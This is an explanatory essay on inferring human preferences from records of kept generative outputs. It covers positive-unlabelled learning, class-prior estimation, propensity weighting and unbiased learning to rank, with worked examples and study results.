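# Learning human preferences from records of what people kept

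## What a record of kept outputs tells and omits

Generative models are programs that produce images, text or computer code on request. To make the outputs ones that people like, developers usually have raters score outputs or compare them in pairs. They train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' judgments, and then train the generative model to score well with the reward model. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that ratings cost money and that users have to interrupt what they are doing to give them.

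Users of these products give hints about what they like through ordinary use. They save one picture and ignore the others, copy an answer into a document, or leave a block of generated code in place. A *kept output* is one that a person saved, enlarged, accepted, left in place or shared. Inferring what people like from kept outputs is harder than it looks, mostly because the records contain almost no reliable evidence of dislike.

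### Three records

Midjourney, an image generator used through the chat service Discord, answers a typed description (a prompt) with a grid of four pictures. A user who likes one can "upscale" it to get a larger version. For *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected prompts from one Discord channel over about five weeks in early 2023 and had 169,620 left after cleaning. Users had upscaled a picture from 25% of them. The researchers take an upscale as a sign of satisfaction. They acknowledge that people sometimes enlarge a picture because it is so bad that it is funny, or to document how they got to the final one, but they expect such cases to matter little. The other 75% of prompts are harder to interpret. Some of those grids presumably contained four bad pictures, but in others the user may have liked a picture at its original size.

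Chatbots leave a different kind of record, because most let users create a public link to a conversation. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 of these shared conversations by searching the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for addresses in the format these links use. A conversation could be included only if its user made a link and that link appeared somewhere the archive had recorded. The collection holds 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT and 946 from Claude. These counts don't show a hundred-to-one preference for ChatGPT, because they also depend on the number of users, their sharing habits and the archive's coverage. The same caution applies when comparing kinds of conversation within one product, where it is much easier to forget.

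The third record is code. Cursor is a programming tool with a built-in agent, a model that edits a user's files by itself. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes the company's "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Even for code, "kept" can mean more than one thing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports separate figures for the share of Copilot suggestions that programmers accept and for the characters they accept and then retain, because programmers later delete some of the suggestions they accept.

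Code disappears for many reasons besides poor quality. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines that humans and agents had added to 215 open-source projects, up to the end of 2025. It also tried to predict which files containing agent code somebody would later modify. Predictions based on the text of the code had an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the file's size and recent changes did better, at 0.78, which suggests that even a good line is at risk in a busy file. An edit is also not necessarily a complaint about the code. Of the commits (recorded sets of changes) that touched agent code, 35.6% fixed bugs, while 38.3% made improvements or added features.

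Findings about code survival also depend on how one counts. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) returned to the same projects and ran 22 versions of a cross-project comparison between human code and code from Devin, an autonomous agent. When they treated lines as independent, 15 versions showed people modifying Devin's code sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels.

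Code can stay in place without anyone having read it, and its survival is then weak evidence that somebody liked it. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, relays usage data from Cursor in which the share of AI changes added without a manual check rose from 10% to around 40% in a month.

### Shown, liked, acted on

The word "kept" covers three events. The system shows the person an output (*exposure*), the person likes it (*preference*), and the person does something that leaves a trace. Midjourney shows four pictures together in a grid, so exposure is rarely in doubt, and most of the uncertainty is about whether the person acted on a preference. Users have certainly seen the conversations they share, but people rarely share a conversation, however good. Images and conversations enter the record only if somebody acts, whereas code stays in it unless somebody removes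 it. A log of surviving code should therefore miss fewer good edits, and include more bad ones, than a log of images or conversations would.

The notation here follows the survey by Bekker and Davis (2020), *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Let x stand for everything on record about an output: the prompt, the output itself, its position on the screen, perhaps who the user was. Let y = 1 if the person likes the output, or would like it on seeing it, and y = 0 otherwise. Let s = 1 if the log lists the output as kept. The log contains x and s, and never y. The *propensity* is the probability that a liked output ends up on record as kept:

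e(x) = P(s=1 | y=1, x)

The propensity, meaning the probability that a liked output is recorded as kept, is the probability that the person saw the output times the probability that they acted after seeing it. Bekker and Davis (2018) make a similar split for hospital records in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*. If doctors test both ill and healthy patients but record only the positive results, the propensity for an illness is the probability of a test times the probability that a positive result is recorded.

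By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that the log lists an output as kept is

P(s=1 | x) = e(x) P(y=1 | x) + P(s=1 | y=0, x) P(y=0 | x).

If people never keep what they dislike, the second term is zero and what remains is the equation behind most of the methods in this field:

P(s=1 | x) = e(x) P(y=1 | x)

A developer can estimate the left side by counting, but the right side is the product of two unknowns. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for a user copying a chatbot's answer. The user copies the answer when they like it and are in the mood to act. The other three combinations (liked but not in the mood, disliked but in the mood, disliked and not in the mood) look the same in the log, because none of them produces a copy.

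The *class prior*, α = P(y=1), is the share of all outputs, kept or not, that people like. The *label frequency*, c = P(s=1 | y=1), is the share of liked outputs that people keep. When the log covers everything the model produced, c = P(s=1)/α, so you can compute either from the other. Kept outputs are a distorted sample of liked ones, because outputs with features x are e(x)/c times as common among kept outputs as among liked outputs.

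Some logs omit the outputs that people didn't keep. Midjourney's channel includes grids from which nobody enlarged a picture, and Cursor needs a record of what its agent proposed to compute the fraction that users kept, but ShareChat contains only shared conversations. When a log contains only kept outputs, which Bekker and Davis call the case-control scenario, the analyst needs a separate sample of ordinary outputs for comparison. A clean sample is hard to find. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analyses ShareChat alongside WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who opted in to logging, but warns that contrasts between the two also reflect differences in geography, model versions and how much of each response was preserved.

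### Gaps in data, and choices from a set

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing, using a scheme that dates to Donald Rubin's work in 1976. Suppose some people leave the income question on a survey blank. If they do so by accident, incomes are *missing completely at random*. If young people skip the question more often, but people of the same age skip it equally often whatever they earn, incomes are *missing at random*. The gaps then depend only on age, which the survey recorded, so an analyst can correct for them by working within age groups. If people skip the question because of what they earn, incomes are *missing not at random*. Grouping the answers by recorded features will not fix this, so the analyst needs outside information or an assumption about how the gaps arise.

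Kept outputs always belong to the last type, in which a value's absence depends on the value itself, because a log can show that y = 1 but never that y = 0. The field borrows the two milder ideas and applies them only among liked outputs. Under *selected completely at random* (SCAR), every liked output has the same propensity. Under *selected at random* (SAR), the propensity varies, but only with recorded features. Bekker and Davis note that the resemblance to the older terms holds only within the liked outputs. Even so, the names make the situation sound better than it is. If people save a picture only when they love it, or because they happened to need a new wallpaper that day, and nothing in x reflects this, then even SAR fails.

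The other borrowed theory is about choices. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item i a positive strength v(i) and set the probability that i wins a comparison with j at v(i) / (v(i) + v(j)). Developers commonly use this rule to train reward models on pairwise ratings. In 1959 Duncan Luce generalised it to any *choice set*, the options in front of a person. The probability of choosing i is then v(i) divided by the sum of the strengths of everything in the set. If a user sees four pictures with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, the probability of picking the second is 2/8, or 25%. If the first picture fails to load, that probability rises to 2/4, or 50%, although the second picture is no better than before.

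So the rule's accuracy depends on the list of options it is given. That list should usually include "None of these" too. If that option has a strength of 24 in the same example, the user keeps something 8 times out of 32, which happens to match the 25% in the Midjourney data. Without it, the rule can't show whether the user liked anything, since even four terrible pictures include a least terrible one. Luce's rule also assumes that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. This assumption is less accurate for near-duplicates, because two almost identical pictures tend to split the votes of the people who like that sort of picture, and four answers to one prompt can be very similar.

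### Five assumptions

Methods for learning from kept outputs lean on some mix of the following.

1. **People like what they keep.** *FABRIC* (2023), a paper on adapting image generators to individual users, adopts this openly for pictures from a site where people post their favourite generations. Wang and colleagues assume it as well, and list mistaken clicks among the problems they leave for later work. The joke upscales on Midjourney are exceptions, and so, probably, is a good deal of unread code.
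2. **The propensity is constant.** This is SCAR. It makes the mathematics easy, since ranking outputs by how often people keep them then ranks them by how much people like them. It is also hard to believe for a general chatbot. Wang and colleagues give the example of users who copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from open-ended chat, satisfied or not.
3. **The propensity depends only on recorded features.** This is SAR, a weaker demand than a constant propensity, and it shifts the burden onto the log. If position on the screen affects what people click, as it does with search advertisements, then the position has to be in x.
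4. **Positivity.** Every liked output has a propensity above zero. The *logging policy*, the system that decided what people saw while the log was collecting, can break this by never showing some kind of output. So can privacy. If nobody would ever share a conversation about an illness, a collection of shared links has no such conversations to learn from, and giving extra weight to the ones it does have will not conjure them up.
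5. **The analyst knows the choice set.** For a grid of four this looks safe, at least until one asks whether the user looked at all four. For a shared conversation it is unclear what the alternatives even were. The user's other conversations? The answers the model might have given instead?

### Portraits and diagrams

A log can be badly misleading even when it is collected without mistakes. In an invented example, a model produces 500 portraits and 500 diagrams, and people keep only outputs they like. They like 40% of the portraits and keep half of those, perhaps to show to friends. They like 60% of the diagrams but keep only a tenth of those, because they read a diagram once and close it.

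| | Portraits | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 500 | 500 |
| Liked | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) |
| Propensity | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Kept, and so in the log | 100 | 30 |
| Kept, as a share of those produced | 20% | 6% |
| Weight on each kept item | 2 | 10 |
| Liked, as the weights recover it | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) |

People like the diagrams better than the portraits, but a developer who goes by the share kept, 20% of portraits and 6% of diagrams, would conclude that portraits are more than three times as good. Training on the 130 kept images as they stand would overrepresent portraits, which make up 77% of those images but 40% of the images people like.

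Knowing the overall level of satisfaction does not fix the comparison. Suppose the developer learns from an accurate survey that people like half of all the images. The label frequency is then 130/500, or 0.26. If the developer assumes that this figure applies to both kinds of image and divides by it, the estimates are 77% for portraits and 23% for diagrams. These average to the correct 50% but put the two kinds in the wrong order.

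With the correct propensities, each kept portrait counts as 1/0.5 = 2 liked portraits and each kept diagram as 1/0.1 = 10 liked diagrams, which recovers the true rates of 40% and 60%. This correction is somewhat fragile, since three extra diagrams kept by chance would raise the estimate for diagrams from 60% to 66%. The larger difficulty is that the example supplies the propensities. A real log would contain the 20% and the 6%, but not how to split each into a liking rate and a propensity. The 6% could equally come from people who like 6% of diagrams and keep every one they like.

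### Four views of what to do

Learning from positive and unlabelled examples (PU learning) treats the outputs people did not keep as an unknown mixture of liked and disliked ones, and corrects the classifier for that mixture. Inverse propensity weighting counts each kept item 1/e(x) times, as in the table. Its best-developed form is unbiased learning to rank, which corrects clicks on search results for where and whether the results appeared. Joint estimation fits models of preference and propensity together to find the pair that best explains the log. The remaining approach is to train on the kept outputs as they are. It assumes that people's selection carries enough information about their preferences, and that an unreliable correction could do more harm than no correction.

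The deepest disagreement is over whether liking can be separated from exposure in a log at all. In statistical terms, the question is whether preference is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would narrow it to one answer. Weighting avoids this question if somebody has measured the propensities separately, for instance by experiment, but joint estimation cannot. Bekker and Davis, who proposed a joint estimation method in 2018, call the problem ill-defined without further assumptions, since a low chance of being liked and a low chance of being recorded explain an unkept item equally well. Researchers also disagree about which of the five assumptions hold for generated images and conversations, and about whether a wrong correction does more harm than no correction. The last dispute is about what happens to a model trained on the result, and to the next model, which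 is trained on the outputs people kept from the first.

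## Treating outputs that were not kept as unlabelled

The quickest way to train a classifier from a log is to label kept outputs as liked and all others as disliked, but many of the "disliked" labels can be wrong. In the example of the portraits and diagrams, people liked 500 of the 1,000 images but kept only 130 of those. The other 370 would be labelled "disliked", so 43% of the 870 "disliked" labels would be wrong. PU learning leaves the outputs that were not kept unlabelled and assumes only what share of the whole set people like.

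This is the best argument for the approach, and it applies well beyond pictures. Bekker and Davis give the example of medical records, which list only the diseases that doctors have found in a patient. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so it would be reckless to train a program to assume that everyone without a diagnosis is healthy. With generated outputs, a developer who assumes that people disliked whatever they didn't save makes the same mistake, and also trains the next model to avoid what people enjoy without saving.

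### Dividing by a constant

The central result comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. It starts from the equation given earlier for people who keep only what they like:

P(s=1 | x) = e(x) P(y=1 | x).

Under SCAR the propensity e(x) equals the label frequency c for every output, and therefore

P(y=1 | x) = P(s=1 | x) / c.

An ordinary classifier trained to tell kept outputs from unkept ones estimates P(s=1 | x). A developer can train on the crude labels and divide the resulting probabilities by c, so the labels do less damage than you would expect from the 43%.

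Ranking doesn't even require the division, because dividing every probability by the same positive number preserves their order. A developer who only wants to pick the best of four candidate pictures can use the crude classifier without knowing c. The correction matters when the developer needs absolute probabilities, for instance to discard everything that people probably dislike. The usual cut-off of 50% then becomes c/2, or 13% when c is 0.26. At that value of c, a 50% cut-off would reject everything, because P(s=1 | x) can never exceed c.

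Elkan and Noto also turned the result into a way of weighting the training data. Each kept item counts as one liked item. Each unkept item counts as a fraction w of a liked item and 1 − w of a disliked one, where

w = (1 − c)/c × P(s=1 | x) / (1 − P(s=1 | x)).

They tried both versions on a real problem, finding proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. They had 2,453 records from the database and 4,906 from a general collection. Earlier work had shown that 348 of the general records also belonged in the database. If a human expert accepted 100 false alarms, the weighted version would miss 7.6% of the relevant records, compared with 9.6% for the best earlier method. The earlier method also needed 621 rounds of training to find its settings, while the weighted version needed two. The test was fairly easy, because the database already held 88% of the relevant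 proteins in the study and only 7% of the unlabelled records were relevant. In the invented image log, people keep only 26% of what they like, and 43% of the unlabelled images are good.

### A loss without negatives

Dividing by c works for classifiers whose outputs are accurate probabilities. A more general approach changes what the classifier minimises. Let L⁺ be the penalty that a classifier incurs on an output if people like it, and L⁻ the penalty on the same output if they don't. The risk, meaning the average penalty over everything the model produces, is

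R = α E_liked[L⁺] + (1 − α) E_disliked[L⁻],

where α is the class prior and E stands for an average over the group named. A log has no confirmed dislikes from which to compute the second term. But all outputs together are a mixture of liked and disliked ones, so

E_all[L⁻] = α E_liked[L⁻] + (1 − α) E_disliked[L⁻].

Solving for the last term and substituting it into the first equation gives

R = α E_liked[L⁺] + E_all[L⁻] − α E_liked[L⁻].

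The expression no longer includes the disliked outputs. Under SCAR, the kept outputs are a fair sample of the liked ones, so a developer who knows α can estimate every remaining term. For any fixed classifier, the resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average.

*Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014) derived a version of this for counting classification errors. It needed a loss for which L⁺ and L⁻ always add up to the same number. The hinge loss does not have this property. In a test on handwritten digits where 90% of the unlabelled digits were positive, the hinge loss generally led to every digit being called positive, which got about 10% wrong, while a loss with the property got between 1.4% and 8.9% wrong. Losses with the property are not convex, however, so a search for the minimum can get stuck in a poor solution.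 *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), by the same three researchers, removed the restriction by applying different loss functions to the positive and the unlabelled examples. This matched the accuracy of the non-convex method with much less computation.

Unlabelled data can even be better than a modest number of real negatives. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a comparison of error bounds from 2016 which favours PU learning whenever

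α/√(kept) + 1/√(unlabelled) < (1 − α)/√(confirmed dislikes).

Suppose people like half of all outputs, and a developer has 1,000 kept outputs and a million unlabelled ones. By this rule, the developer would need about 880 confirmed dislikes before ordinary training was likely to work better. The rule assumes SCAR, a known α and a fairly simple model.

### When the risk falls below zero

The estimate fails with a flexible classifier such as a large neural network. This is easiest to see when the log contains everything the model produced. Each unkept item then counts as one disliked item, and each kept item counts as 1/c liked items and 1 − 1/c disliked ones. For c = 0.26, that is 3.85 liked items and minus 2.85 disliked ones. Because of the negative count, the estimated loss falls as the classifier gets worse at labelling kept items as disliked, and a classifier that can memorise its training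 data will lower the estimate this way.

Suppose a network has memorised the log of 1,000 images. It gives each of the 130 kept images a 99% chance of being liked and each of the others a 1% chance. With the usual logarithmic penalty, its estimated risk is about −1.7 per image. Its true risk on those images is about +1.7, because it gives only a 1% chance to the 370 images that people liked but did not keep. Raising the 99% to 99.9% lowers the estimated risk further, to about −2.5, and the estimate keeps falling without limit as that chance approaches 100%.

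Kiryo and colleagues noticed that the part of the formula that stands in for the dislikes, E_all[L⁻] − α E_liked[L⁻], equals an average of penalties and so cannot really be negative. Their estimator puts a floor under it:

R = α E_kept[L⁺] + max{0, E_all[L⁻] − α E_kept[L⁻]}.

During training, the program checks this difference on each small batch of data. If the difference is below zero (or below a small tolerance), the program takes a step in the opposite direction, which undoes some of the memorising. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but this error shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

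In one experiment they trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. With the unbiased estimate, the risk on the training data kept falling, but the risk on new digits stopped improving and ended up higher than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. The non-negative estimate gave a lower risk on new digits than either, and it also prevented overfitting on all four of their larger benchmarks. It is still used as a starting point. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), for instance, adapts it to data where one class is rare. The floor stops a network from lowering its estimated risk by pushing part of the estimate below zero, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if the kept outputs weren't a fair sample of the liked ones.

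### Where the class prior comes from

All of these formulas need α or c, and a log supplies neither. A wrong value can do serious damage to training. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that, in their 2014 version, a developer who plugs in an estimate a when the truth is α trains for a class prior of (2a − α)/(2a − 2α + 1). If people like 50% of outputs and the developer assumes 40%, the classifier behaves as if the figure were 37.5%. At an assumed 25%, half the true value, learning fails altogether. Errors matter less when most outputs are good. A guess of 80% when the truth is 90% has the effect of 87.5%. Kiryo and colleagues tested their own estimator with errors of up to 20% in either direction and found that guessing too low generally hurt more than guessing too high. On one image benchmark, the best results came from a class prior 20% above the true one, probably because a larger value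 also reduces overfitting.

Elkan and Noto preferred to estimate c by setting aside some kept items and averaging the classifier's P(s=1 | x) over them. Their proof requires that any item with the same features x as one of these be positive, since only then does P(s=1 | x) equal c. This is much more plausible for whether a protein belongs in a database, which is fairly clear-cut, than for whether someone likes an output.

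The image example shows how much this matters if we change it so that SCAR holds. People still like 40% of the portraits and 60% of the diagrams, but now keep 26% of the liked images of either kind. The log then contains 52 kept portraits (10.4% of those produced) and 78 kept diagrams (15.6%). If the classifier's only input is the kind of image, its average output over kept images is 0.135, about half the true c of 0.26. The developer would conclude that people like 96% of the images.

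Other estimators need weaker assumptions. One takes the highest value of P(s=1 | x) as c, which is correct if people always like at least one kind of output. Another scales up the distribution of the kept items until it fits as closely as possible under the distribution of all items. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) develops this second method further. In the modified example, both methods give 83%, which is still far from 50%, because people like only 60% of the diagrams and like no other kind of image more often.

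More data would not help, as *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows algebraically. If we relabel a random portion of the liked items as disliked, the distributions of all items and of liked items stay the same. Only α changes, and we cannot detect the change from the data. In the modified example, any class prior from 13% (people keep everything they like) to 83% (they like every diagram) fits the log perfectly.

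Researchers usually exclude this ambiguity by assuming *irreducibility*. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020), following Blanchard and colleagues, defines this as the requirement that the distribution of disliked items not be a mixture that contains the distribution of liked items. Irreducibility fails in the example, where the disliked images are 60% portraits and 40% diagrams, because two parts of the liked images' distribution (40% portraits and 60% diagrams) mixed with one part pure portraits gives the same proportions. It holds only if dislikes almost vanish relative to likes in some region of the data, however small, and it is hard to think of a kind of picture that nobody dislikes. A developer who needs the level is probably better off asking a random sample of users whether they liked what they got. A developer who needs only the order does not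 need to estimate α as long as SCAR holds, since diagrams rank above portraits at every value between 13% and 83%.

### One sample or two

PU methods also differ in what they assume about the unlabelled data. In the *one-sample* setting, a single log covers everything the model produced, with some items marked as kept. In the *two-sample* setting (the case-control scenario described earlier), the kept items are collected separately from the unlabelled ones, which represent all outputs, including good ones. The unbiased and non-negative estimators assume two samples. The ambiguity just described is present in both settings, and irreducibility removes it in both, although Elkan and Noto thought that the class prior could be estimated only from a single sample.

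The two settings are easy to confuse, and confusing them can make a model less accurate. If a developer takes a log, removes the 130 kept images and uses the other 870 as the "unlabelled" set, the share of liked images in that set is 43%, compared with 50% in the full log. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the literature had tested two-sample methods on unlabelled sets made this way. The methods then got worse as the number of labelled positives grew, because every label took another positive item out of the unlabelled set. The remedy is to put the labelled items back when computing the loss on unlabelled data. On one task built from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this raised the unbiased estimator's accuracy from 80.2% to 85.9% and the non-negative estimator's from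 82.0% to 85.5%. It helped in most of the paper's comparisons, but not all.

Researchers had often tuned PU methods on validation data with labelled negatives, which PU methods are supposed to do without. In the same benchmark, Wang, Wu and colleagues compared 17 algorithms on four datasets using two validation measures that need no labelled negatives. *Proxy accuracy* is 2α times the share of labelled positives classified as positive, plus the share of all items classified as negative. Under SCAR this equals the true accuracy plus α, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as true accuracy. *Proxy AUC* measures how often a labelled positive scores higher than an unlabelled item, and does not require α.

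On the first CIFAR-10 task, tuning by proxy accuracy instead of true labels lowered nearly every algorithm's accuracy by less than three percentage points. The exception was Holistic-PU, a method from 2023, which dropped from 81.8% to 50.2%, no better than chance. Dist-PU was the most accurate on this task, at 87.1%, but PUSB was best on a second CIFAR-10 task and P3MIX-C on another set of photographs. The unbiased estimator of 2015, once repaired, was only about one point behind Dist-PU on the first task, so a decade of newer algorithms has evidently improved accuracy less than careful handling of the unlabelled set has.

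### Other people's writing as unlabelled data

Researchers have recently begun applying PU learning to language models. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a model write like a particular user. It uses the user's past texts as positive examples and other users' texts for contrast. As with other unlabelled data, treating these contrasting texts as negatives causes problems. Other users' headlines, for example, share grammar, relevance and genre conventions with the target user's own, so a model that learns to avoid them will also unlearn those qualities.

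Their method, C-BPO, therefore treats the other users' texts as unlabelled. It scores a text by how much more probable the personalised model makes it than the starting model does:

r = β log( probability under the personalised model / probability under the starting model ).

With σ the logistic function, which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, and δ a reference level, the penalties are L⁺ = −log σ(r − δ) and L⁻ = −log σ(δ − r). The method then minimises

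E_user[L⁺] + 1/(1 − α) × max{0, E_others[L⁻] − α E_user[L⁻]}.

This is the non-negative estimator, except that it weights the two classes equally instead of by their shares. The reference level is the midpoint between two running averages of r, one for the user's texts and one for everyone else's, so that it doesn't drift when one group is larger. To set α, the researchers train a classifier to tell the user's texts from the others' and apply a version of Elkan and Noto's estimate.

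They tested C-BPO on five writing tasks, mainly with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They drew as many texts from other users as from the target user. The scores below use ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a generated text shares with what the user wrote.

| Task | User's texts only (OPPU) | Others' texts as negatives (BCO) | Model-generated negatives (CoPE) | Others' texts as unlabelled (C-BPO) |
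|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

On all five tasks, treating other people's texts as negatives was worse than ignoring them, and treating them as unlabelled was better. On ROUGE-L, a related score that takes word order into account, C-BPO scored highest on four tasks and CoPE scored slightly higher on Reddit posts. The best α was higher when Ma and colleagues picked other users whose texts closely resembled the target user's, as expected if α measures overlap.

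The gains are modest but consistent, and they support the central intuition of PU learning, that it is harmful to label something bad merely because nobody labelled it good. They are weaker evidence for the theory, because the other users' texts contain none of the target user's and so are not literally a mixture of that user's likes and dislikes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, reinterpret α as an "empirical correction coefficient", and say the results are sensitive to it. The data also consists of texts that people wrote rather than model outputs that they kept, and an output can resemble a user's old reviews without pleasing the user.

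### The wrong order

The original portraits-and-diagrams log violates SCAR, so Elkan and Noto's formula, which divides by the overall label frequency c (0.26 here), gave 77% for portraits and 23% for diagrams instead of 40% and 60%. Dividing by a constant cannot change the order of two items. That was convenient for ranking, but here it means that no value of c can put the diagrams first.

The weighted version goes wrong in the same way. It counts each unkept portrait as 71% liked, when the true figure is 25%, and each unkept diagram as 18% liked, when the true figure is 57%. With the cut-off at 13%, the classifier approves every portrait and rejects every diagram, which classifies 400 of the 1,000 images correctly, compared with 600 if it did the opposite.

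Tuning would not reveal the mistake, because proxy accuracy also relies on SCAR. Subtracting α gives an estimated accuracy of 77% for the bad classifier and 23% for its opposite. The benchmark of Wang, Wu and colleagues could not have exposed this kind of failure either, because in its one-sample setting every positive item has the same chance of being labelled. Some researchers let the propensity vary, as in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, but they then have to estimate it or assume something else about how people choose what to keep. The mistake can't be detected from the log in this example, because people would also keep 20% of portraits and 6% of diagrams if SCAR were true and they liked 77% of portraits and 23% of diagrams.

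## Weighting kept items by their chance of being seen and kept

You can't tell from a log of kept outputs whether people saved few diagrams because they disliked them or because they seldom save diagrams. Search engines have a similar problem that is easier to solve. People click the tenth result less often than the first, partly because it is worse and partly because few of them look that far down. The engine sets and records each result's position, so its operators can move a result, count the clicks again and find out how much of the difference came from position. They can correct the log by giving more weight to clicks on results that few people saw. Operators of recommendation systems can do the same.

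### The position-based model

Search researchers usually start from the *position-based model*. If a search engine shows result d at rank k, then

P(click on d at rank k) = p_k × r(d),

where p_k is the probability that a user looks at rank k, and r(d) is the probability that the user finds d relevant, which is the search field's word for preference. The model assumes that attention depends only on the rank, and that users click every relevant result they look at and nothing else. It is a special case of SAR, with p_k as the propensity and the rank as the only feature that affects it.

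*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) used this model to derive the estimator that most later work builds on. Suppose a new ranker would place result d at rank new(d). A simple measure of its error is the sum of the ranks it gives to the relevant results, so a lower sum is better. But the log lists only the clicked results, which come disproportionately from the top of the page. To correct for this, the estimator divides each click's contribution to the sum by the propensity at old(d), the rank where the user saw the result, so a click at a rank that only a tenth of users look at counts ten times.

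Let c(d) be 1 if the user clicked d and 0 otherwise. The average of the estimate is then correct:

E[Σ c(d) × new(d) / p_old(d)]

= Σ p_old(d) × r(d) × new(d) / p_old(d)

= Σ r(d) × new(d).

The second line replaces c(d) with its average under the position-based model. The third line cancels the propensities, which must be above zero for every relevant result.

Unclicked results add nothing to the sum, so there is no need to know which of them the user looked at. Only the relative sizes of the propensities matter, since doubling them all would halve every ranker's score without changing their order. The method also works when each search occurs only once, unlike older methods that estimate the relevance of each result from repeated searches. That would help with prompts, most of which presumably occur only once.

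Some mistaken clicks are harmless too. If users click a fixed share of the irrelevant results they look at, at every rank, the weighted count of every irrelevant result rises by the same amount, so the better of two rankers still gets the better score on average.

Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks, using search results that human judges had already rated. The simulated users had a 10% chance of looking at the tenth result, and about a third of their clicks were on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted ranker approached the quality of one trained on the judges' ratings. A ranker trained on the raw clicks did better than the weighted one when there were few clicks, but it barely improved with more, because the extra clicks carried the same bias.

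Simulated clicks follow the position-based model by design, so a live test is more informative. The researchers trained rankers on 21 days of clicks, about 7,200 in all, from a search engine for scientific articles. They compared pairs of rankers by mixing their results into one list and counting which ranker's results got more clicks. The weighted ranker beat the unweighted one on 95 searches, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It beat the engine's hand-tuned ranker on 87 searches, lost on 48 and tied on 83.

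### Measuring the propensities

The most direct way to measure p_k is to shuffle the results at random for a small share of users, but those users then get badly ordered results. Shuffling makes the results at every rank equally good on average, so any difference in click rates between ranks must come from position.

Swapping two results does less damage. If users click a result 30% of the time at rank 1 and 12% after it is swapped with the result at rank 4, then p_4/p_1 is 0.4. The result's relevance cancels because the same result is shown at both ranks. Joachims and colleagues ran this experiment for a week on the article search engine, swapping the top result with one at a random rank down to 21. After smoothing, the lowest propensity was about 0.12 times the propensity at rank 1. Other researchers have swapped only neighbouring results, which users notice even less, but comparing distant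 ranks then requires multiplying many estimated ratios, so the errors build up.

A company that has tried several rankers on live traffic may already have the data it needs. Suppose one ranker placed an article second, another placed it fifth, and the company randomly chose which one handled each search. Comparing the article's click rates in the two positions is then as good as a swap, a method called *intervention harvesting*. The comparison is unreliable if the company used the two rankers for different kinds of users, who may also differ in what they find relevant.

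All three methods measure exposure, which is only part of the propensity for a kept output. In search, people have to click a relevant result to read it, so researchers can mostly ignore the decision to act, but people can like a picture without saving it. In the example of the portraits and diagrams, the propensities could be 0.5 and 0.1 even if people saw every image, and moving the diagrams around the screen would not reveal how many people liked one and closed it without saving it. To measure that, a developer would have to ask a random sample of users which outputs they liked and check how many of those the log lists as kept.

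### Repairing the weights

Even correct weights can produce erratic estimates. If people like a fraction γ of some kind of output and the propensity is e, each output's weighted count has a variance of γ(1/e − γ). This is a special case of a formula that Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) derive in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*. When people like half the outputs, the variance is 0.75 for a propensity of 0.5 and about 50 for a propensity of 0.01. With 100 outputs at a propensity of 0.01, the estimated share of liked outputs would be right on average but typically off by 71 percentage points.

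The usual remedy is *clipping*, which replaces every propensity below some threshold with the threshold. In this case, a threshold of 0.02 would halve the weights. The estimate would average 25% instead of the correct 50%, but its typical error would fall from 71 points to 43. With 10,000 outputs, the same clipping would raise the typical error from 7 points to 25. Joachims and colleagues likewise found that clipping helped when they had few clicks. In *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, Oosterhuis (2022) knew of no way to reduce the variance of these weights without introducing bias, and remarked that in practice people often apply "unbiased" methods in a biased form.

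Another failure comes from trust. Users click the top results partly because they assume that the search engine knows best, so they make more mistaken clicks there than further down. The click probability becomes

P(click on d at rank k) = α_k × r(d) + β_k,

where β_k is the probability that a user clicks an irrelevant result at rank k, and α_k is how much that probability rises if the result is relevant. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that in general no set of inverse weights can remove this bias.

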